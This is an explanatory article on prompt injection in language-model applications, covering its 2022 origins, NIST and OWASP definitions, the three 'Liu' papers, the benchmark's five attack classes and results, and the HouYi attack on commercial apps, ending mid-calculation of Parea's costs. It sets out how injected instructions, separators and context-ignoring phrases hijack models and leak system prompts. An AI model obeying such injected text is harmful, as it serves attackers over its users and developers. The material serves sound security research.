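# Prompt injection in large language models, from the 2024 Liu papers to instructions hidden in documents

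## What prompt injection is and which papers "Liu 2024" refers to

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network like the one behind ChatGPT that takes in text and produces text in reply. An attacker places an instruction in the text that the model will process, and the model follows it instead of, or alongside, the task set by the legitimate user or developer. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé instructing automated screening software to report a qualification the applicant lacks. A visitor to a company's website might type a command that makes its chatbot print its confidential setup text.

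Research on prompt injection goes back only to 2022. Three of the papers that later work cites have a first author named Liu, and their dates are so close that "Liu 2024" can mean any of them. The three papers also study different attackers, and the difference depends on how applications built on language models put a prompt together.

### How an application assembles a prompt

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Yupei Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "LLM-integrated application" for software that queries a language model to complete a task for a user and returns the reply. The software sends the model an instruction prompt, in which the developer or user tells it what to do, along with the data to work on. The data often comes from an outside source, such as a web page, a social media post or a file.

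Their running example is a hiring manager who screens applicants. The instruction prompt asks whether the applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, and requests a yes or a no. The data is the text that a converter has pulled out of the applicant's PDF résumé. If *s* stands for the instruction prompt and *x* for the data, the application sends the model the prompt

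*p* = *s* ⊕ *x*,

where ⊕ means joining two strings end to end. The model, written *f*, returns *f*(*p*), and the hiring manager sees the answer.

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Yi Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe the same design from the service provider's side. The provider writes a prompt in advance, with an empty slot for whatever the user enters. The model's output may go straight to the user or first trigger another step, such as a call to an outside service.

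The weakness comes from joining the texts into one string, *p*. Before the model processes *p*, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then builds its reply one token at a time, calculating from all the tokens so far how probable each possible next token is. The hiring manager's question and the applicant's résumé go into that calculation as one sequence. Most chat systems put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model more likely to follow instructions on one side of a marker and not those on the other, but nothing outside the model enforces this.

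The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. An attacker who can write to the data can therefore insert instructions for the model.

A blanket rule against acting on anything in the data would not fully solve the problem either, because users sometimes want the data to shape what the model does, as when they ask it to follow the steps in a manual or answer the questions in an email. The model would have to determine whether the user meant a given sentence to have that effect.

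### Early history

The problem got its name in September 2022. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he instructed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text was itself a command to print a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and an instruction to keep translating, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

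A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that the attack was a security exploit, not just an academic curiosity. Companies were already selling products that added a customer's input to a pre-written prompt and sent both to GPT-3. Willison also got the model to print the pre-written prompt, which could harm a startup if that prompt is its main asset. On 15 September a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon used prompt injection to make it post nonsense words and a threat to overthrow the president.

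Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as part of the command.

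Willison hoped for something similar from language models, with one parameter for the instruction and another for the data, but did not know whether anyone could build it. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and was still open to injection through the data. Four days after the first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable way to beat prompt injection. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

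Academics were already studying the problem when Willison wrote his first post, which linked to a very recent paper on the susceptibility of language models to handcrafted inputs, so it is hard to credit any one person with the discovery. Later authors tend to treat a 2022 study by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro as the starting point. Xiaogeng Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, call it pioneering and adopt its division of attackers' aims into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. Goal hijacking makes the model produce text chosen by the attacker, regardless of the user's instructions. Prompt leaking makes it reveal earlier instructions in the prompt, as Willison had done with the translation prompt.

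In Goodside's examples, the user typed the hostile text. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues shifted attention to attackers who never touch the application. Many applications had by then gained access to the internet, so an attacker could leave instructions where an application would later retrieve them. As Yi Liu and colleagues summarise that work, the attacker can place the hostile text passively on a website or in a social media post, or send it actively, for example by email. The Twitter bot's owners suffered from what their own users typed, whereas the victim here is a user who asks an ordinary question and receives an answer that a stranger has shaped.

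### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Security writers now call prompt injection direct when it comes from the person who submits the prompt to the application, and indirect when it comes through content that the model processes for someone else.

NIST's definitions, published in March 2025, distinguish direct from indirect attacks by whether the attacker is the system's primary user or a third party. The broadest direct class is the "direct prompting attack", in which the primary user is the attacker and needs only to be able to send the system queries. Direct prompt injection is the part of that class in which the user's instructions follow higher-trust ones, such as those of the application's designer, in the same prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the third party needs control over a resource that the model will take in, such as a document or a web page. NIST observes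 that these attacks often harm the primary user.

The other common reference is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. Its definition is wider than NIST's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it covers input from a malicious actor or a legitimate user that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Taken literally, that includes input from a customer who confuses a chatbot by accident. The formal definition from Yupei Liu and colleagues is narrower because it requires an attacker with a chosen task, and it suits cases in which somebody deliberately planted an instruction.

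Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI systems, explains the OWASP entry in more detail. Injection is direct when a user, or someone with the user's access path, supplies the input. It is indirect when the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. An injection hidden in a résumé is indirect even though the applicant uploads the file, because the screening tool's user is the hiring manager, who wrote or chose the instruction prompt, and the applicant controls only the data. Injection is also indirect when an employee uploads a supplier's contract to an assistant without knowing that the supplier has planted an instruction in it.

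People often use a third term, jailbreaking, loosely for all of this. It means getting a model to do a task it would otherwise refuse, for instance by wrapping a dangerous request in a role-play. A jailbreak is defined by the content of the request, which the developer wants the model to decline whoever makes it. Prompt injection depends instead on where the request came from, and the request itself may be harmless. When an applicant's hidden line makes the screening software print "yes", the attack undermines the hiring manager's screening but breaks none of the model's safety rules, because no model has been trained to refuse to print that word.

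Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, and standards bodies define them differently. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques a third party can use in an indirect attack. An earlier edition of OWASP's *LLM01* gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. According to Respan, the 2026 edition treats it as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. Anyone comparing older figures for "jailbreaks" and "injections" has to check which definitions the writer used.

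Prompt injection has held first place in all three editions of the OWASP list. The 2026 ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed.

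### What a document holds and what a reader sees

An instruction in a document can escape notice because a language model may receive text that a person reading the page would not see. A PDF or word-processor file typically contains machine-readable characters, called its text layer, and directions for drawing the page. A person sees the drawn page, while software that prepares the file for a model often extracts the characters and drops most of the information about their appearance. Some differences between the two are innocent. Character-recognition software may give a scanned letter a text layer that includes misread words, and writers attach descriptions to pictures for blind readers. Yupei Liu and colleagues mention the hostile version in a footnote to their hiring example, noting that text added by an applicant could be invisible to a human and still turn up in PDF-to-text conversion.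 NIST also lists the non-visible portions of a resource among the places where attackers hide injections. Document-based injection, which is indirect injection carried by a document, also includes visible instructions, such as one in ordinary print on the last page, if the model acts on them.

### Three papers by three Lius

A citation to "Liu 2024", or to "Liu 2024a" and "Liu 2024b", may refer to any of the following papers.

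| Paper | First posted | Question | Where the attacker's text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Liu and colleagues, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* | June 2023 | Can an outsider with no knowledge of an application's internals make real commercial services depart from their purpose? | The attacker's own input as a user |
| Yupei Liu and colleagues, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* | October 2023 | What exactly counts as prompt injection, and how do known attacks and defences compare in a common test? | The data that the application processes |
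| Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* | March 2024 | Can an algorithm write injected text that works across different user requests and different data? | External data, such as a PDF that a user wants summarised |

Only the third paper first appeared in 2024. Yupei Liu's paper was a 2023 preprint, published in 2024 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, so either year is defensible. Some bibliographies also give 2024 for Yi Liu's. The letters after the year don't reliably identify a paper, because each bibliography assigns its own. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, for example, cite Yupei Liu's paper as "2023c". One 2025 paper on peer review combines Yi Liu's title with Yupei Liu's venue, and so cites a publication that does not exist.

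The mix-up matters because the papers support different claims. Yi Liu and colleagues study attackers who use an application themselves, and their threat model explicitly excludes poisoning the outside resources that the application consults. Their results are evidence about direct injection, but they provide little evidence about whether an instruction inside a manuscript would sway a model that a reviewer has asked to assess it. Yupei Liu and colleagues allow for that situation, because their attacker can alter the data but not the instruction prompt. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues concentrate on indirect injection, which they consider more challenging and dangerous. They stress one difficulty for the author of a hostile document, who usually has to write the injected text before knowing what the user will ask.

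Yi Liu and colleagues use "direct injection" for one pattern, in which the attacker appends a command to the input. NIST and OWASP use the term more broadly, and in their sense every attack Liu and colleagues ran was direct, including those that followed other patterns.

When a citation gives only a surname and a year, the surrounding sentence usually shows which paper is meant. A count of vulnerable commercial products, or a mention of the attack method HouYi, points to Yi Liu's paper. A comparison of ten defences, or the terms "target task" and "injected task", suggests Yupei Liu's, and a search that uses a model's gradients suggests Xiaogeng Liu's. A mention of seven language tasks fits both of the latter two papers, because Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues modelled their choice of tasks on Yupei Liu's benchmark.

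## Five attack classes in the benchmark by Yupei Liu and colleagues

Yupei Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, a standard test for comparing attacks and defences, around an attacker who knows little about the software being attacked. A job applicant who plants an instruction in a résumé is usually in roughly this position.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker knows that the application uses a language model and can put any text into the data, but can't change the instruction prompt or the model. In the experiments, the attacker doesn't know the wording of the instruction prompt, which model the application uses, or whether the developer added worked examples to the prompt.

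The attacker doesn't need access to the application either. Some published methods need many rounds of queries and replies to build the injected text. A user trying to steal an application's confidential prompt can send it queries and see the replies, but as Yupei Liu and colleagues point out, a job applicant may have no way to test a doctored résumé on the employer's software before submitting it.

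The attacker's aim can be narrow or broad. A spammer may want a filter to label a spam message "non-spam", which is one of the filter's normal answers. Another attacker may want the same filter to do something unrelated to its purpose, such as summarize a long document.

### The definition and the general formula

In this framework, a task consists of an instruction and data. The user's task is the target task, with instruction *s*ᵗ and data *x*ᵗ. The attacker's task is the injected task, with instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ. A prompt injection attack modifies *x*ᵗ so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

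In the hiring example, *s*ᵗ is the question about three years of PyTorch experience and *x*ᵗ is the text of the résumé. The applicant's instruction *s*ᵉ is the word "Print", and the data *x*ᵉ is the word "yes". An attack, written *A*, is any method of turning these ingredients into compromised data:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ).

The application then sends the model the prompt *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃* instead of *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ. Nothing else changes. If the attack works, the hiring manager sees "yes".

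The formula lets the attacker choose any injected task, including one of the same type as the target task. It also makes success measurable, because a researcher can check whether the model's reply is a correct answer to the injected task.

The word "instead" makes the definition stricter than it may look. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, illustrate prompt injection with a travel planner that writes the seven-day itinerary its user asked for and then recommends a hotel site that carries a virus. The planner has done both the user's task and the attacker's. The definition can cover this case if the injected task is "write an itinerary with this link in it", but the benchmark doesn't test such cases. Its injected tasks compete with the target task, and an attack counts as successful only if the model answers the attacker's question.

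### The five classes

In all five classes, the attacker appends the injected task to the end of the target data. The classes differ in what comes between the two. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, a paper that shares four authors with the benchmark, call this part the separator. If *z* stands for the separator, every class has the form

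*x̃* = *x*ᵗ ⊕ *z* ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ.

The naive attack uses an empty separator, so "Print yes" directly follows the résumé text. The attack relies solely on the model's tendency to follow an instruction wherever it appears.

The escape-characters attack puts a special character, such as a line break or a tab, before the injected instruction. Writers use line breaks to separate pieces of text, and the attacker hopes the model will take the break as the end of the résumé and the start of a new request.

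In the context-ignoring attack, the separator is a sentence instructing the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The attack exploits the same instruction-following that makes the model useful to the hiring manager. The prompt now contains two conflicting instructions, and the later one explicitly cancels the earlier one.

The fake-completion attack inserts a false reply to the target task, as though the model had already answered the hiring manager. In a chat, a new request naturally follows a finished answer. An attacker who knows the target task can write a convincing false reply, such as a short made-up summary for an application that summarises texts. Otherwise, the attacker can use a generic statement that the task is done. Yupei Liu and colleagues used the generic version in their experiments, so their scores may understate what a better-informed attacker could do.

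The combined attack, which they introduced, uses all three devices together: special characters, a false reply and an instruction to disregard what came before.

These explanations of why each class works are conjectures, because the experiments measured how well the attacks worked, not what happened inside the models.

### How the benchmark tests an attack

Yupei Liu and colleagues ran the tests on ten models. The smallest were two open models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest was GPT-4, which they used for most of the detailed comparisons.

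Liu and colleagues chose seven common language tasks. Five are classification tasks with two labels, in which the model decides whether two sentences are equivalent, a message is hateful, one sentence follows from another, a text is positive or negative, or a message is spam. The other two are grammar correction and summarization. Each task served as both a target task and an injected task, which gave 7 × 7 = 49 pairs.

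In one of these pairs, the application asks the model whether a text message is spam. The attacker has added a second text to the message, with an instruction to judge that text's sentiment. The attack succeeds if the model reports the right sentiment. This is harder than "Print yes" because the model has to carry out the injected task correctly and can't just repeat a word.

For each task, Liu and colleagues drew 100 examples as target data and a separate 100 as injected data. This gave 10,000 possible combinations for every pair of tasks, and they sampled 100 of them to save money. The range of tasks is one of the benchmark's strengths, because testing a defence against only a single injected prompt can make it look better than it is. Jia and colleagues later criticised several papers on defences for doing this.

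The benchmark put the instruction prompt in GPT-4's "system" message, which developers use for their own instructions, and the data in the "user" message. The attacks worked even though GPT-4 received markers showing where the instruction ended and the data began. But chat models also learn to follow requests in the user message, so the test doesn't show how GPT-4 would have treated the same text in a slot reserved for data.

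Five of the 49 pairs use the same classification task twice. In spam detection, if the target message and the injected message are both harmless, "non-spam" is the right answer to both questions, so it is unclear which one the model answered. Yupei Liu and colleagues therefore gave the two texts opposite labels. But when a task has only two labels, a model that ignores the injected instruction and misclassifies the target text gives the attacker's answer by accident. GPT-4 got only 73% of the equivalent-sentence questions right with no attack, so some of the apparent successes in that pair may be errors. The effect on an average over 49 pairs is small.

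### Why there are two measures of success

The attack success value (ASV) is the model's average score on the injected task while under attack:

ASV = the mean of *M*ᵉ[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*), *y*ᵉ],

where *f* is the model, *y*ᵉ is the correct answer to the injected task and *M*ᵉ is the usual way of marking that task. For a classification task the mark is 1 for the right label and 0 for anything else. For summarization it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's summary shares with a reference summary. For grammar correction it is a similar comparison with reference corrections, called GLEU. Because these two give partial credit, the average isn't strictly a rate of success, and Jia and colleagues give this as the reason for speaking of a "value".

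ASV mixes two things: whether the model obeyed the attacker, and how good it is at the task the attacker set. The matching rate (MR) separates them by changing the standard of comparison. It replaces the correct answer with the answer the same model gives when somebody asks it to do the injected task openly:

MR = the mean of *M*ᵉ[*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*), *f*(*s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ)].

In one pair of tasks, the application asks GPT-4 whether two sentences are equivalent, and the attacker injects a request to summarise another text. The attacker largely takes over the application, even though the ASV is only 0.41. The MR is 0.82, which means GPT-4's replies under attack are close to the summaries it writes on request. The ASV is low because even a good summary often uses different words from the reference, and GPT-4 also scores 0.41 when asked openly for the same kind of summary.

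The score a model gets when asked openly to do the injected task is therefore a rough ceiling for ASV, which can exceed it because of sampling. When the attacker injected grammar correction into the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 scored 0.57 on grammar correction under attack and 0.54 when asked openly.

MR can also understate an attack's success. With spam detection as the target task and sentence equivalence as the injected task, GPT-4 had an ASV of 0.75 but an MR of only 0.66. It answered the attacker's question about as accurately as it normally would, but its answers often differed from the ones it gave when asked directly. On questions a model finds hard, different surrounding text may be enough to change its answer, so a middling MR doesn't prove that the model resisted the attack.

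### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the average ASV over all 49 pairs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The combined figure for GPT-4 is the mean of the 49 scores in the paper's per-task table.

| Class | What comes between the data and the injected task | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A special character, such as a line break | 0.66 | 0.64 |
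| Context ignoring | An instruction to disregard earlier instructions | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | A false reply to the target task | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Combined | All three devices | about 0.75 | 0.71 |

When given the seven tasks directly, GPT-4 scores about 0.76 on average, calculated from the same per-task table. The combined attack came very close to this ceiling, and the naive attack, which inserts an instruction without separators, reached about four fifths of it. Most of the combined attack's effect therefore came from the presence of an instruction in the data, and the separators added the rest.

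The combined attack beat the others on all but a few pairs, where fake completion did slightly better. Fake completion came second on both models. Escape characters and context ignoring finished in a different order on each model, but the gap was 0.01 both times, which is too small to rank them.

Over all ten models, the combined attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average MR of 0.78. The choice of target task made little difference, with averages between 0.59 and 0.64. Adding worked examples of the target task to the instruction prompt also did little to weaken the attack. Both results suggest that an attacker who hides instructions in a document can do well without knowing what the user will ask.

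The choice of injected task mattered more. Sentiment analysis had the highest average ASV, at 0.89, and summarization the lowest, at 0.34. Yupei Liu and colleagues suspect that easier tasks are easier to inject. That may be partly right, but much of the gap comes from how the tasks are scored. The same two tasks are also the extremes on MR, but the gap is smaller, with scores of 0.90 and 0.67.

### Model size and vulnerability

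The combined attack tended to work better on larger models. The Pearson correlation between a model's parameter count and its average score was 0.63 for ASV and 0.64 for MR, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4 had the highest averages on both measures, and the 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model, had higher averages than the 13-billion version. Yupei Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

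This finding was about the models of 2023, and the evidence was thin even for them. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.63 is on the conventional borderline of statistical significance. The paper lists GPT-4 at 1.5 trillion parameters, more than four times the size of the next model, so GPT-4 has a large influence on the result. That size is an estimate, because OpenAI withheld the number from its technical report. The pattern also has exceptions. Google's Bard, listed at 137 billion parameters, averages about 0.69 across the per-task scores, while the slightly larger GPT-3.5-Turbo averages about 0.61.

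The same tendency appears in several later studies. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports experiments from 2022 on the GPT-3 family, in which larger models were generally easier to attack, although the small Babbage model appeared more vulnerable than the larger Curie. The paper also attributes this tendency to the ability to follow instructions, since a model that can only translate will translate an injected instruction instead of following it.

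*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compares three of Meta's Llama models with no added defence. The most capable, Llama 3.3 70B, was the easiest to attack on every benchmark in the comparison. It has the same number of parameters as the less capable Llama 3.1 70B, so size can't explain the difference between those two, but skill at following instructions might.

The pattern is uneven or absent in other studies. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines models that sort documents by their relevance to a search. Larger models were more vulnerable in most settings. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but erratically in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. In one setting, an attack succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest Qwen 3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 3% of the time against the 1.7-billion version.

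*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found no consistent correlation between a model's size and its susceptibility to attack. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks on Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version and 42.5% against the 14-billion-parameter version, though the larger model ran in a compressed form that might have affected its behaviour. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 27.1% of the time, although it is close in size to the smaller Qwen model and did similarly well on the legitimate task.

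In a public competition, contestants tried to make agents take harmful actions through indirect injection. Across all the models tested, robustness depended more on a model's family and training recipe than on its raw capability. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models were harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that contestants succeeded in 1.3% of chats with Haiku, 1.0% with Sonnet and 0.5% with Opus. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also both more capable and harder to attack than its older Nova 1 Premier.

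*Meta-SecAlign* also supports this view, since training the three Llama models to resist injection lowered the attack success rate against all of them. The 2023 correlation probably arose because developers had taught their models to follow instructions well but had done much less to teach them whose instructions to follow. Larger models don't have to be more vulnerable once developers train them to make that distinction.

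### How far the results apply to documents

The texts in the benchmark are short, such as text messages, single sentences and pairs of sentences, while a résumé fills a page or more and a scientific manuscript can run to dozens of pages. The injected task always comes at the end of the data, right before the model replies. The results therefore don't show whether a model would act on an instruction in the middle of a long manuscript.

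The benchmark also starts with plain text, so it skips the step in which software converts a file for the model. That conversion can determine whether an attack works. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections in web pages over 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in a minority of runs, but did so much more often when software had flattened the page into plain text than when they received the page's underlying code. This was partly because models given the code often failed to produce any usable answer, so the low attack success rate there isn't evidence of resistance. A résumé screener that extracts a PDF's text layer flattens the file in the same way, so the benchmark's plain text is a realistic substitute for that tool's output, provided the hidden line survives extraction.

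Cui and colleagues criticise the benchmark most directly, calling it a "simplistic in-lab setting". Its target tasks have short instructions written by researchers, and its injected tasks are all harmless. To see how much this matters, they combined 37 target tasks, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack wordings, for 143,745 queries to each model's applications. Seven of the target tasks came from the benchmark, and the other 30 were real applications from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots.

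The real applications were easier to attack. With Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against them and 12% against the benchmark's tasks, and the rate for the most vulnerable application was 66%. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to how open-ended the applications are. A chatbot that accepts almost any request can easily mistake an injected task for a second request from its user, whereas a model given one narrow question is more likely to stick to it. If that is right, a general assistant asked to "look at" a document is at more risk than a screening tool limited to yes-or-no answers.

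The 12% is consistent with the much higher scores in the original benchmark because the two measure different things. Cui and colleagues included injected tasks that violate the models' usage policies, such as requests for help with fraud, and counted an attack as successful if the reply was relevant to the injected task and wasn't a refusal. On Llama 3, attacks with harmless injected tasks succeeded 48% of the time and attacks with prohibited ones 13%. The benchmark's scores are therefore of little use for judging attacks that seek forbidden content. They are more useful for judging attacks that seek permitted output, such as a "yes" for an applicant or a kind review for an author.

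The five attack classes still worked well in this wider test. Cui and colleagues took their five simple attack wordings from the benchmark and compared them with 16 complex ones, mostly elaborate role-plays or other jailbreak texts. On Llama 3, the simple wordings succeeded 40% of the time and the complex ones 25%, possibly because safety training has already covered the elaborate texts, while a plain instruction looks like something an ordinary user might type.

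All five classes are hand-written, and Yupei Liu and colleagues left algorithmically optimised attacks to future work. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues then studied these, and in their tests the combined attack sometimes scored zero, so its success in one benchmark doesn't guarantee success in another. An average can also understate the threat from an attacker who can try several classes, because, as Jia and colleagues note, only one has to work. The same caution applies to the benchmark's ten defences, and Yupei Liu and colleagues found none of them sufficient even against these simple attacks.

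The benchmark's most obvious limit is its models, all ten of which date from 2023 or earlier. It also gives them no tools to act with, so *PIArena* (2026) places it among benchmarks for general language tasks and lists tests of agents separately. *INFUSE* (2026), one of those agent tests, covers 19 newer models. A language model acting as judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. No model refused outright in more than 1.0% of runs. These percentages aren't comparable with an ASV of 0.75, because the tasks and scoring differ, but they show that indirect injection still worked on newer models in 2026.

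## Users attacking commercial applications in the study by Yi Liu and colleagues

In the 2023 study by Yi Liu and colleagues, the attacker is a user of a commercial product who can type anything into it, read the reply and try again. The attacker can read the product's public documentation but doesn't know its instruction prompt or internal design. Because the attacker is the user, all of the study's results concern direct prompt injection. In Yupei Liu's benchmark, by contrast, the attacker can write to the data but may never see the application.

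### Why older attacks mostly failed

Yi Liu and colleagues began with a pilot on ten commercial applications, two each for business analysis, customised chatbots, writing, code and product descriptions. They tried three known attacks, which correspond to the naive, escape-characters and context-ignoring classes in the benchmark. They tested each attack with three different requests, making five attempts per request.

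Of the 90 combinations of application, attack and request, only 13 worked. Twelve of these involved the two chatbots, and one involved a tool that generates web interfaces. None of the attacks worked on the other seven applications.

Even the naive attack did well in the benchmark, which sent its text straight to a model and scored the raw reply. A commercial product surrounds the model with other software, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The success against the two chatbots fits the later finding by Cui and colleagues that open-ended applications are easier to attack.

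One of the three reasons Yi Liu and colleagues give for the failures is that, in some applications, the pre-written prompt led the model to treat the user's input as data. For example, a tool that writes product descriptions may treat a command as something to describe. A short instruction to disregard earlier text had little effect when the surrounding prompt was long and specific.

Some applications also had format rules for input or output, so the model could follow the attacker's instructions without the application ever displaying the result. This seemed to happen with the web-interface tool, because the context-ignoring attack was more likely to work when the request also asked for output in a form the tool would display.

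Finally, several applications worked in steps and put a time limit on each. A tutoring application might ask for a question, clarify it and then answer it. If a hijacked reply took too long to generate, the application might not show it.

Format rules and time limits make it harder for the attacker to get a usable result, but they don't make the model better at telling instructions from data. A user can also learn about them by using the product.

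### The three parts of a HouYi prompt

Yi Liu and colleagues designed their own method, HouYi, to overcome these obstacles. A HouYi prompt has three parts:

- The framework is an ordinary input for the application in question, such as a genuine question for a decision-making tool. It keeps the application working normally, so that it accepts the input and displays the output.
- The separator is meant to make the model treat everything before it as finished, and what follows as a new instruction instead of more data.
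- The disruptor contains what the attacker actually wants, such as a copy of the application's instruction prompt.

HouYi's three-part prompt is close to the general formula in Yupei Liu's benchmark. The framework takes the place of the target data *x*ᵗ, the separator is *z*, and the disruptor is the injected task, *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ. The main difference is that HouYi fits the separator to the application, based on what the attacker has learned from its replies. A job applicant who never sees the employer's screening tool can't do this, so HouYi's success rate is a poor estimate of how well a résumé with injected instructions would work.

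### Results on 36 applications

For the main test, Yi Liu and colleagues added 26 applications from an online directory of AI tools, choosing ones that were open to the public and used a language model. They tried to make each application do five things: reveal its instruction prompt, write a piece of code, add chosen text to a reply, write spam, and ask users for personal information. They made five attempts at each and checked the results by hand. An application counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, and server errors caused by an attack did not count.

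By this standard, 31 of the 36 applications, or 86%, were vulnerable. In 27 of them, every attempt at every applicable goal succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against eight of the ten applications from the pilot, up from three, although some requests differed between the two rounds.

Ten vendors confirmed the findings. Three agreed to be named: Notion, a workspace product with more than 20 million users; Writesonic, a writing assistant; and Parea, which rewrites people's prompts to get better answers from ChatGPT. The findings for the other 21 applications rest on the researchers' own checks.

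Five applications resisted the attacks. Three used models specialised for a narrow job, such as customer service or storytelling. The fourth, which turns learning into a game, parsed and reformatted the model's output several times before showing it. The fifth combined a language model with a text-to-speech model to produce guided meditations. Yi Liu and colleagues say only that an attack on it would need carefully designed prompts, so it may have been secure or just awkward to test.

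The figure of 31 shows that the weakness was widespread in 2023 but gives little indication of how serious each case was. Some of the applications were general assistants, including one that offered conversation on various topics, and getting such a product to write code barely departs from its purpose. The sample came from a directory, so 86% isn't an estimate for commercial software as a whole. Yi Liu and colleagues expected some of the vulnerabilities to become impossible to reproduce as vendors added protections and changed models.

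They also tried six defences that developers were using at the time, most of which work by rewording or rearranging the prompt. They report that HouYi could get past all of them, but they judged this by manual inspection and give no success rates.

### Leaked system prompts

Yi Liu and colleagues closely examine two harms, including prompt leaking, in which an application reveals its instruction prompt, which developers often call the system prompt. Of the 31 vulnerable applications, 13 revealed theirs in at least three of five attempts. The study marks this goal as "not applicable" for the other 18 and explains that some applications have no conventional prompt to reveal. That may be true, but an outsider can't easily distinguish an application without a prompt from one whose prompt is hidden.

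An apparent leak may also be false, because a model asked for its instructions can make some up. Yi Liu and colleagues therefore checked with the providers.

Writesonic, which had more than 200,000 active users at the time, confirmed its leak. In the leaked text, the company instructed its chatbot to keep a positive bias towards the company and to present its products as the best choice when users asked for comparisons. Customers reading the chatbot's advice would probably want to know about these instructions, so a leak can also inform the public.

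Yi Liu and colleagues treat the leak mainly as a theft of intellectual property. They built a mock application with the leaked prompt, asked it and the original the same questions, and found the answers strikingly similar. The evidence is weak, because the one question they quote asks for the capital of the United States, which almost any chatbot would answer the same way whatever its prompt. However, Writesonic's developers accepted that the leak could have the consequences the researchers described.

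OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, by contrast, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Users can work out many of an application's rules just by using it, even if they never see the exact wording. The real faults are putting passwords in the prompt and relying on the model to enforce permissions. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 written into its prompt. A customer who reads the prompt gains very little if the bank's other software enforces the limit, but if the bank relies on the prompt alone, it has a problem even without a leak.

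This advice is about security and doesn't remove the commercial worry that a competitor may copy a leaked prompt. But it means a startup can't count on secrecy to protect its prompt.

### Free use of the developer's model

The other harm is stolen computation, which Yi Liu and colleagues call prompt abuse. A developer usually pays the model's provider for each token the application sends or receives, so a user who makes the application do unrelated work gets it at the developer's expense. In the case study, Parea was supposed to improve the wording of a question, and the researchers made it write a sorting program as well.

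They put the possible loss to Parea, which was free to use, at $259.20 a day. The calculation assumes that an attacker gets 90,000 tokens a minute through the application, at the GPT-3.5 Turbo price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens:

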